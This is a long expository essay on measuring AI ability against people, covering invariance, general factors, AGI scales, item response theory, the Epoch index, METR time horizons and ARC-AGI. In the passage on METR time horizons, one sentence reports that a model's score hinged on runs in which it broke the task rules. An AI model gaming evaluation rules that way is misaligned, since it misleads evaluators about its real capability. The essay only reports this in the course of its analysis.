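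Most research on measurement invariance in AI concerns personality, and its results may not apply to ability tests. On a personality test, a model can agree that it is inventive whether or not it is. Solving an equation correctly is evidence of some ability, though not necessarily the one people use to solve it.

Sühr and colleagues extend their argument to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. MMLU, a widely used exam, has 1,763 questions about law and only 303 about chemistry. Extra training on law could therefore raise a model's total considerably, but it would be absurd to say the training had made the model more intelligent. The researchers still consider benchmarks useful for ranking models that have learned from the same data.

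Their strongest point is that test scores may not predict a model's behaviour as well as they predict a person's. Passing a bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate won't make up cases. GPT-4 passed one too, yet an American judge later penalised three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. People who have the knowledge that the exam tests usually also have habits that it doesn't test, but nobody can assume the same of a model.

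But an exam can be informative without measurement invariance. If a machine diagnoses a set of patients better than any doctor, that result holds whatever trait is responsible. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only better performance, but in "virtually all domains". Nobody can test a machine in that many domains, so applying the definition involves inferring from a few tests how well the machine will do in the untested ones, and that inference requires invariance.

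### Questions that favour students or chatbots

Psychologists can check ability tests for invariance one question at a time. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a maths test taken by native English speakers and by people still learning English. A question with complicated wording may be harder for the learners than for native speakers who are equally good at maths. This is called differential item functioning, and test makers often remove questions that show it.

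In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) looked for questions of this kind by comparing students with six chatbots, one older and one newer from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 school students and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Each chatbot took both tests 20 times. For every question, the researchers compared students and chatbots that had done equally well on the rest of the test.

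On the chemistry test, the students averaged 71 per cent and the chatbots 76 per cent. These similar averages conceal very different results on individual questions:

| What the chemistry question involves | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of mass in a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
| Concentration after several changes to a solution | 43% | 92% |
| Interpreting a representation of a solution | 92% | 48% |
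| Comparing gas volumes, with a hint hidden in the wording | 78% | 37% |

Their preferred method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions, including these four, and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions as working differently for chatbots. To measure how often it raised false alarms, they reran it 50 times with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. It never flagged a question on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged a few poorly designed questions, including one of the 10 it had flagged for chatbots.

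Two chemistry experts then examined the chemistry questions. They thought the chatbots did well where students tend to have misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. The chatbots did worse when they had to interpret diagrams or subtle wording, or carry out long calculations.

The experiment shows that the chemistry test isn't invariant between these students and chatbots. It can't show how much the two groups differ in chemistry ability, because the method assumes that the rest of the test measures the same ability in both. If something unrelated to chemistry made every question easier for chatbots by the same amount, the method wouldn't detect it. The chatbot sample is also odd, since 120 runs of six chatbots aren't 120 independent examinees, and the newer chatbots scored far above the older ones.

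### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

Another check uses the difficulty of each question. In the Rasch model, a simple formula from test theory, the probability that an examinee of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

An examinee whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. If a test measures the same ability in people and models, the questions that are hardest for people should also be hardest for models.

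Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used the answers of 21 language models to calculate how difficult each exam question was for the models, and compared this with data from human examinees. Each question from the American medical licensing exam, for example, had been field-tested on more than 300 medical students. The table gives the correlation between the two difficulty rankings and, for the third of questions that people found hardest, the share that more than 90 per cent of the models solved.

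| Test | Correlation of difficulty | Hard for people, easy for models |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32.2% |

The medical questions show the greatest difference. Many are presumably hard for students because they concern rare conditions, and a student who knows about rare conditions probably knows the common ones too. A model trained on enormous amounts of text may know both equally well, so its answer about a rare condition reveals less about its other medical knowledge.

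The low correlations exaggerate the disagreement, though. Nearly all the models solved the same three-quarters or so of the medical questions, so it is impossible to estimate exactly how difficult each of those questions was for them. The models also rarely failed questions that were easy for people, with most failing no more than 1.3 per cent of the easiest third. On these exams, the models differed from people mainly by doing well on questions that people find hard, which would not be a reason to deny that a machine is superhuman.

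Other comparisons give mixed results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found weak positive correlations between how hard a set of science questions was for models and human-based measures of difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it found mostly no correlation or a negative one. The match was closer for the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), where puzzles that more people solved were generally easier for models too. But GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts failed.

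*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could find words that fitted spelling rules. The models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92 per cent of the time, although people found these easy and the models clearly knew them.

The meaning of "difficult" can also change from one topic to another. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on trivia questions from beginner to expert level. People's results fell gradually as the questions became harder, but on topics the models knew little about, the models did barely better than chance at every level. The paper suggests that difficulty for a model may depend on how much its training data contains about the topic. A person who fails the beginner questions on a subject will almost certainly fail the expert ones. The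 gap between beginner and expert questions may be as uninformative for a model that knows a subject well as it is for one that knows nothing about it.

### Puzzles from intelligence tests

IQ tests contain few questions about chemistry or trivia because psychologists want to measure reasoning separately from knowledge. The best-known reasoning test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which the examinee works out which figure completes a three-by-three pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models puzzles like these, both as pictures and as rows of symbols, along with tests of working memory and mental flexibility.

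People in an earlier study solved 81 per cent of the picture puzzles. On the multiple-choice symbol puzzles, nine people solved only 43 per cent, and GPT-5 solved 54 per cent. Across the ten models, pictures were harder than symbols. A psychologist who used only the symbol puzzles would conclude that the best models reason better than people, but would probably conclude the reverse from the picture puzzles alone. The two versions contain different puzzles, but if both measure abstract reasoning, the format should matter much less than this.

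In the working-memory test, the examinee searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid opening the same empty box twice. For people, the hard part is remembering which boxes they have already opened. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the models a full record of earlier moves, because a language model keeps nothing from one turn to the next unless it is supplied again. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with the record. GPT-5, with the record, scored 0.63 when given pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when given both pictures and text.

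A person and a model could therefore both score 0.9 on the test, the person by forgetting a few boxes and the model by misreading a few pictures. Providing the record was reasonable, since the models couldn't have done the task without it. But the adapted test no longer measures how much an examinee can remember, so the two sets of scores don't belong on one scale of working memory.

Haznitrama and colleagues also ranked the task versions by difficulty for each examinee and compared the rankings. Two people's rankings typically correlated at about 0.79. GPT-5's ranking correlated with people's at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, while the correlations for the other eight models were close to zero or negative. Perhaps stronger models have difficulty with the same things as people. Two such models and 11 people are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason to run a larger study.

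### Whether AI models have a general factor

Psychologists infer the general factor, *g*, from the correlations between people's test scores. If models' scores are correlated too, a model that is good at mathematics is likely to be good at other things. Several teams have looked for such a factor by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

Early studies found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one dominant factor in a much larger sample. It started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, leaving 591, and used 12 tests on subjects ranging from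 arithmetic to European history.

All the correlations between these tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on varied mental tests. The general factor's share of the variance is the average of the squared loadings, which for the 12 tests comes to

7.87 / 12 ≈ 0.656

or about 66 per cent, compared with 40 to 50 per cent for *g* in people.

Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons for the difference. Models don't get tired, so they can take tests with thousands of questions, and longer tests reduce the noise that lowers correlations in people. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also more alike than those in an IQ battery and included no spatial puzzles.

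The smaller clusters of abilities didn't match people's. Ilić and Gignac sorted the tests into four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. A statistical model with these four groups didn't give a meaningful result. A model with a general factor and just one smaller factor, which combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing, fitted the data much better. This may be partly due to the tests, since the history questions, for example, require both reading and knowledge.

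Ilić and Gignac chose to call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. A model that does well on all 12 tests may have learned a lot of relevant material without being good at unfamiliar problems. They call this achievement, and their data can't rule it out because the tests don't measure how much relevant training each model had received.

Two studies from 2026 support a strong general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on 10 more recent benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks to test whether the factor changes over time.

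Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. This first component is similar to a general factor, but its share of the variance tends to be larger, because it includes some variance that belongs to single tests. He compared four periods using benchmarks for general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming:

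| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall after early 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He thinks AI's abilities are becoming more varied rather than converging on one general ability. That might be true, but four models are far too few to establish it. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance, even if the tests have nothing in common.

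The newest models also had nearly perfect scores on some of the older benchmarks. When every model gets almost everything right, the remaining differences are small and largely due to chance, which is enough to lower the correlations. When Krakauer added each new model to all the earlier ones instead of splitting them into periods, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90 per cent and ended at 93. He describes his results as provisional.

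He also reports that after he removes the first component, seven of the ten correlations between five benchmarks become negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. He interprets this as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But the negative average is a consequence of the method. If five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, removing it leaves remainders that nearly cancel out for each model, so the average correlation between the five remainders must be about −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school mathematics with programming, which suggests two real clusters.

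### Release dates and training data

Correlations between models' scores can arise because developers improve everything at once. Suppose that half of a set of models came out in 2023 and average 40 on each of two tests, and the other half came out in 2025 and average 80. Within each year, scores vary with a standard deviation of 10, and a model's score on one test is unrelated to its score on the other. The gap between the years contributes a variance of 20² = 400, and the differences within a year contribute 10² = 100. The correlation across all the models is then

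400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

although knowing one score would be useless for predicting the other if we already knew the year.

Krakauer tested this explanation on the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance on each benchmark. After he removed this trend, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor in models, but not most of it.

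Shared training data is harder to remove. Most developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of the same few originals. A model with more or better text about both law and medicine will do better at both, even if it has learned them separately. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at and may improve a model on all of them. Sühr and colleagues point out that correlated benchmarks might reflect little more than how much computation developers used for training.

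Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and model size, measured by the number of adjustable values in a model, and the benefit of size diminished as models grew. Whether this undermines the factor depends on why larger models score higher. If they learn every subject better, size may be a cause of a real general ability, much as some feature of the brain might be in people. But if developers give their larger models more practice for every test, the factor reflects that practice.

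### A general factor in each population

Even a perfect general factor among models wouldn't show that they have the same general ability as people, because a factor describes differences within one population. Suppose somebody times runners and cars over several courses. Fast runners will tend to be fast on every course, and so will fast cars, so each group will have a general factor, but it will reflect muscles and lungs in runners and engines in cars. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs and orangutans, as Ilić and Gignac note, but scores on those factors can't be converted into human IQs.

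Correlations between test scores also don't depend on how high the scores are. If every model scored 10 points higher on every test, the models' ranks and the correlations would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac therefore object to using "artificial general intelligence" to mean human-level AI. In psychology, the evidence for general intelligence comes from people at every level of ability, and weak models could show a general factor as clearly as strong ones.

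A general factor among models therefore can't show that a machine exceeds people. The first superintelligence might also be the only one, and researchers can't calculate a general factor for a single mind, because the calculation relies on differences between test-takers. If they added the superintelligence to a large set of weaker models, it might extend the existing pattern, with higher scores on every test. Or it might have learned in a new way and break the pattern, as Krakauer thinks the reasoning models began to do.

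The general factor is still useful for prediction. Some risk scenarios are more plausible if a machine that excels at one thing will be good at others, and this assumption has held fairly well for language models so far. But the benchmarks in these studies mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning. None measures persuasion or military strategy, so the factor doesn't show whether a model that is brilliant at programming would be dangerous in a conflict with people.

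### A scale that ends at a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to apply psychologists' model of human abilities to AI. It gives ten abilities equal weight and requires an AGI's abilities to be at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains, such as smell and touch, because they wanted to assess digital systems.

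The published scores are for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The best models are now more capable than either.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4% | 4% |
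| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored the maximum in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, a combination that hardly ever occurs in people. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. With equal weights, a complete lack of memory storage lowers the total by only 10 points, the same as a complete lack of hearing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises simple averaging.

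The division into ten abilities also has a problem of invariance, because it reflects clusters in people's scores and Ilić and Gignac couldn't find the corresponding clusters in models. A checklist of things people can do is still a sensible way to look for gaps in a machine's abilities, even if those abilities would fall into different groups. But the scores describe how much of the list a machine has covered, and nobody has shown that they measure ten traits in the machine.

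The main difficulty with using this scale for superintelligence is that it stops at the level of a well-educated adult. An IQ test, by contrast, can distinguish such a person from somebody exceptional. GPT-5 already had the full 10 per cent for mathematics, so later models that solved problems mathematicians had worked on for decades can't score any higher, and neither can the best mathematician alive. A machine that had just reached the level of a well-educated adult in all ten abilities would score 100 per cent, the same as one that far surpassed every person who has ever lived.

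A superintelligence might score less than 100. If it outperformed everyone at everything except recognising sounds, it could lose up to 10 points and rank below a machine that only equalled an ordinary graduate. It would probably still meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming people in "virtually all domains".

Hendrycks and colleagues set out to define AGI, so the ceiling serves their purpose. It also makes the weights unimportant at the top, because a machine can reach 100 per cent only by getting full marks for every ability. Without the ceiling, somebody would have to decide how much better than a well-educated adult a machine must be at mathematics to earn 20 per cent instead of 10, and a sufficiently good mathematical system could score above 100 per cent without being able to see, hear or remember anything.

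## Scales that place people and machines together

A scale that stops at a well-educated adult gives every superhuman machine the same score. Several researchers have proposed scales without a ceiling that could include ravens, people and language models. Human test results can show whether such a scale makes sense up to the level of the best person. Beyond that level, its units must be defined some other way, and the proposals differ mainly in how they define them.

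### Tests for other species

Psychologists compared very different minds long before anyone tested a computer, and they learned that an animal can fail a test for reasons other than low intelligence. Gibbons did badly in early experiments that required them to pull in food with a string. In 1967 Benjamin Beck pointed out that the strings lay flat on the ground, where a gibbon's hand can't easily pick them up. When he raised the strings, the gibbons solved the problems almost immediately. Elephants had a similar difficulty with sticks, because they can't smell and feel for food with their trunk while it is holding a stick. In 2011 Foerder and colleagues gave a young elephant called Kandula a large plastic cube, and he rolled it under some hanging fruit and stood on it.

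An animal also needs a reason to try. Nobody can make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, so in the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman recommended testing each species at many levels of hunger and with many sizes of reward. If the fish do worse than the rats at every level, hunger doesn't explain the difference. Researchers can test AI models in a similar way by varying the format of a puzzle or the amount of reasoning a model is allowed to do.

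These precautions make a comparison fairer, but they don't provide a unit of measurement. The usual score is the share of trials that an animal gets right. In one common task, the animal sees food inside a transparent tube and has to reach in through an open end instead of bumping into the side. Ravens got every trial right in a 2016 experiment. Most people presumably would too, so the test can't distinguish a raven's intelligence from a person's.

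### Ability as the difficulty of what an agent can do

José Hernández-Orallo, who helped design the anytime test, proposed a scale with no such limit in his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). He plots the share of tasks an agent solves at each level of difficulty and defines its ability as the area under this curve. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 20 and none above it has an ability of 20.

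This requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on who attempts the task. Hernández-Orallo uses the amount of computation needed to find an acceptable solution from scratch. If the solution is a program *L* bits long that runs for *S* steps, its difficulty is

*L* + log₂ *S*

and the difficulty of the task is the lowest value that any acceptable solution has. There are 2^*L* programs of length *L*, so running each of them for *S* steps takes 2^*L* × *S* steps, and the formula is the logarithm of that number. A 30-bit solution that runs for 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 30 + 10 = 40, which corresponds to about a trillion steps of blind search. Each further unit doubles the search.

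The unit has the same meaning at 80 as at 40, whether or not anyone alive can solve a task of difficulty 80. Among these proposals, this is the clearest answer to the problem of measuring ability beyond that of the best person. But nobody can calculate the simplest way to cure a disease or negotiate a treaty, so the scale works only for small artificial tasks. It also depends on a reference machine, as universal intelligence does. Another problem is that agents rarely search blindly. A child who has learned long division can carry out a procedure that would take an enormous search to find, so the child's score would reflect the teacher's knowledge.

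### Estimating difficulty from people's answers

Most test makers estimate difficulty from results instead, using a family of methods called item response theory. In one of these, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's answers.

In the Rasch model, the odds of success depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the scale has no true zero. But it has a unit, because each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by *e*, or about 2.72. An examinee with even odds on a question would have odds of about 20 to 1 after gaining three units. The Rasch scale improves on IQ points, which express only a rank, and nothing in its formula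 limits it to human levels of ability.

The problem is the data. Suppose 1,000 people, all with the best person's ability of 3, attempt two very hard questions. Question A has a difficulty of 13 and question B has a difficulty of 20.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of correct answers from 1,000 people | 0.05 | 0.00004 |
| Chance that a machine with an ability of 16 succeeds | 95% | 2% |

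Suppose 1,000 people try two questions, A and B, which are so hard that almost certainly nobody will solve either. A machine finds A easy and B nearly impossible, but the human data are identical, with 1,000 wrong answers to each question. These data can't give even a rough estimate of how hard either question is. The harder we assume a question is, the better that assumption fits a record of only wrong answers, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite for both. For the same reason, a machine that solves every question has an infinite estimated ability.

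If some other machines can solve A but not B, we can use their results to order the questions by difficulty. To estimate how far apart the questions are, we would need machines that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at each. The part of the scale above the best person would then depend entirely on which machines people happened to build and test.

### Joining benchmarks together

AI researchers face a similar problem even when they compare only machines, because each benchmark becomes too easy for new models within a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that the best models have scored between 88 and 93 per cent on MMLU since 2024, and that differences within so narrow a range could be due to chance. Researchers replaced MMLU with harder exams, such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which the top score rose from 13.4 per cent at its release in early 2025 to 44.7 per cent by spring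 2026. But models that took only the old exam can't be compared directly with models that took only the new one.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI join many benchmarks into one scale. They treat a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a question. A model with capability *C* should achieve a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

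where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* expresses how sharply its scores rise with capability. Models that have taken more than one benchmark connect them. Suppose that *a* is 1 throughout and that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50 per cent on it and a middling model 88 per cent, which gives them capabilities of 0 and 2. The middling model scores only 12 per cent on a hard benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 4. If a new model scores 73 per cent on the hard benchmark, its capability is 5. It is five units ahead of the old model, although the two have never taken the same test.

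Ho and colleagues found that capability on this scale has risen in a roughly straight line over time, even though their calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power. The scale became the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two points fix the index as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale, so it doesn't require human scores.

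This makes the index suitable for comparing one superhuman machine with another, as long as someone can write questions that the weaker machine sometimes fails. Comparing rates of progress is harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This comparison is meaningful only if a point near the top of the index represents as much capability as a point lower down. The top of the index depends on newer benchmarks, and too few old models score well enough on these to link them securely to the older benchmarks.

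The index also can't show what a model with a given score can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which six models attempted tasks from the work of Epoch's own staff. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the index. The benchmarks that make up the index evidently leave out something an employer wants.

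### Scales of what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) object to scales that depend on a population of test-takers. Item response theory works well for people because samples of people change slowly, but developers replace AI models within months, and each new group of models can change the estimates. The team therefore measures the demands of each task without looking at who has solved it.

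They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions for each level. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, and modelling other people's minds. Five concern branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might be at level 4 for modelling minds, but it gets 0 for quantitative reasoning because it needs none.

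GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their answers until they reached a consensus. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

Zhou and colleagues could then describe a model's ability on the same scale as the demands. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they took only the questions on which no other demand was higher and looked for the level at which the model succeeded half the time. That level, the model's ability, was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B. It barely depends on the mix of questions. The model got 62 per cent of the selected questions right. Repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would push its average below 40 per cent, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability.

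Benchmark designers often make tests harder by making them longer, and the scale for length accounts for this. For example, getting ten simple sums right in a row is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require better arithmetic.

These profiles can explain failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task demands 4. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict success, using the demand levels and each model's results. On familiar kinds of task, the program separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative and gave more accurate probabilities. On tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen, it did substantially better than predictors based on the wording of the questions. This is good evidence that the scales capture something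 real about current language models.

It is less clear what the levels would mean beyond human ability. Zhou and colleagues call the scales absolute and say they could add questions at level 7 or 8 for future systems. But somebody would have to write a rubric for level 8 and find examples, and an annotator would have to recognise which tasks belong there. We might manage this for logic puzzles by adding premises, but a theory that nobody can follow would be much harder to grade. The length scale has a more specific problem, because its levels correspond to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need.

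### How long a task takes a person

METR uses human time as its main unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

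ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side is then 0, so log₂ *t* = α/β. If α is 3, β is 0.5 and *t* is in minutes, the time horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The agent's chance of success on a task four times as long would be about 27 per cent.

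A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

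Horizons have grown very quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's at about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

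The estimates have become less precise as they have risen. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do almost every task in the set, leaving few long ones it might fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model broke the rules. The estimate was 11.3 hours if these runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

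### Whether an hour always means the same thing

A time horizon is measured in hours, which, unlike IQ points, have a true zero and a fixed length. But METR uses hours to measure the difficulty of tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian tested whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time people take. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, then compared those estimates with the human times.

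Overall, the time a task took people was a good predictor of how hard it was for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those now available should follow the same pattern as existing ones, so doubling the horizon from one month to two might require a great advance or almost none.

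They also found that METR's published horizons nearly coincide with a rescaled version of each system's general ability, as estimated using item response theory. METR's chart may therefore mostly show ability, with hours as convenient labels. This would make the trend more trustworthy but weaken the claim that a system with a 12-hour horizon matches 12 hours of human work.

The time people need for a task predicts its difficulty for AI less well outside software, so a single time horizon can't describe AI's uneven abilities. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little to do with AI's success at understanding videos. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on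 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Tasks that no person can finish

METR's method cannot assign a time to a task that nobody finishes, because there are no successful times to average. METR could leave such tasks out, but then it would lose the best evidence that a machine exceeds people. It could also ask an expert to estimate how long a person would take, as it already does for many tasks that people could presumably finish. For 29 per cent of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, the time was an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement. In January 2026, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

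An expert who estimates that a programming task would take a person 20 hours may be wrong by a factor of two, but a person could finish the task. For a problem that no one has been able to solve, the expert could answer a hundred years or never, and the machine's time horizon would depend on which answer the expert chose.

The method has a problem even before this point, because it leaves out failed attempts. Suppose four professionals try a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 8 hours, and two give up after 20. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times only, which is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, so the estimated speed of progress doesn't depend much on this choice.

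Ignoring failures matters more for tasks that only exceptional people can do. If one mathematician in a thousand can prove a theorem and takes three hours, the proof counts as a three-hour task, shorter than a day of routine data entry. Human time is therefore a better measure of a speed superintelligence than of a quality superintelligence, which would stand out by solving problems that most people could never solve.

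The length of a human career also limits this scale. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours. Starting from a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, a machine would reach 80,000 hours in a little over three years, if the trend held. Tasks longer than a career would require teams, but METR's tasks are ones a person can do alone. METR (2026) warns that even a horizon of months or years is hard to interpret, since most projects of that length involve working with others. A system that could do three years of programming alone might therefore not be able to run a three-year project.

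### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now a series called ARC-AGI, avoid the problem of unsolvable tasks by using only puzzles that people can solve. The first version appeared in 2019. For the second, in 2025, the designers tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved within two attempts. The third version, from 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

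| Version | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% on average on the public evaluation puzzles | 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 with a very large computing budget (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% on average | 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | people can complete every game | below 1% for the best models at its release (March 2026) |

The human and AI results for the first version come from different sets of puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable. Companies have released several generations of models since March 2026, so the last figure shows only how AI first performed on the new games.

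Each version of ARC-AGI showed a human advantage that the previous version no longer did. This helps researchers find what machines lack, but the series can't measure how far a machine exceeds people, because a group of people can already solve every task and the maximum score is therefore a human level by design. ARC-AGI-3 goes a little further by counting how many actions a player needs compared with people. Actions have a unit and a zero, so in principle the count could show that a machine needs half as many as the best person. But if a good player needs 25 actions to finish a game and the shortest route takes 20, even a perfect player can save only five.

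### Generality in place of intelligence

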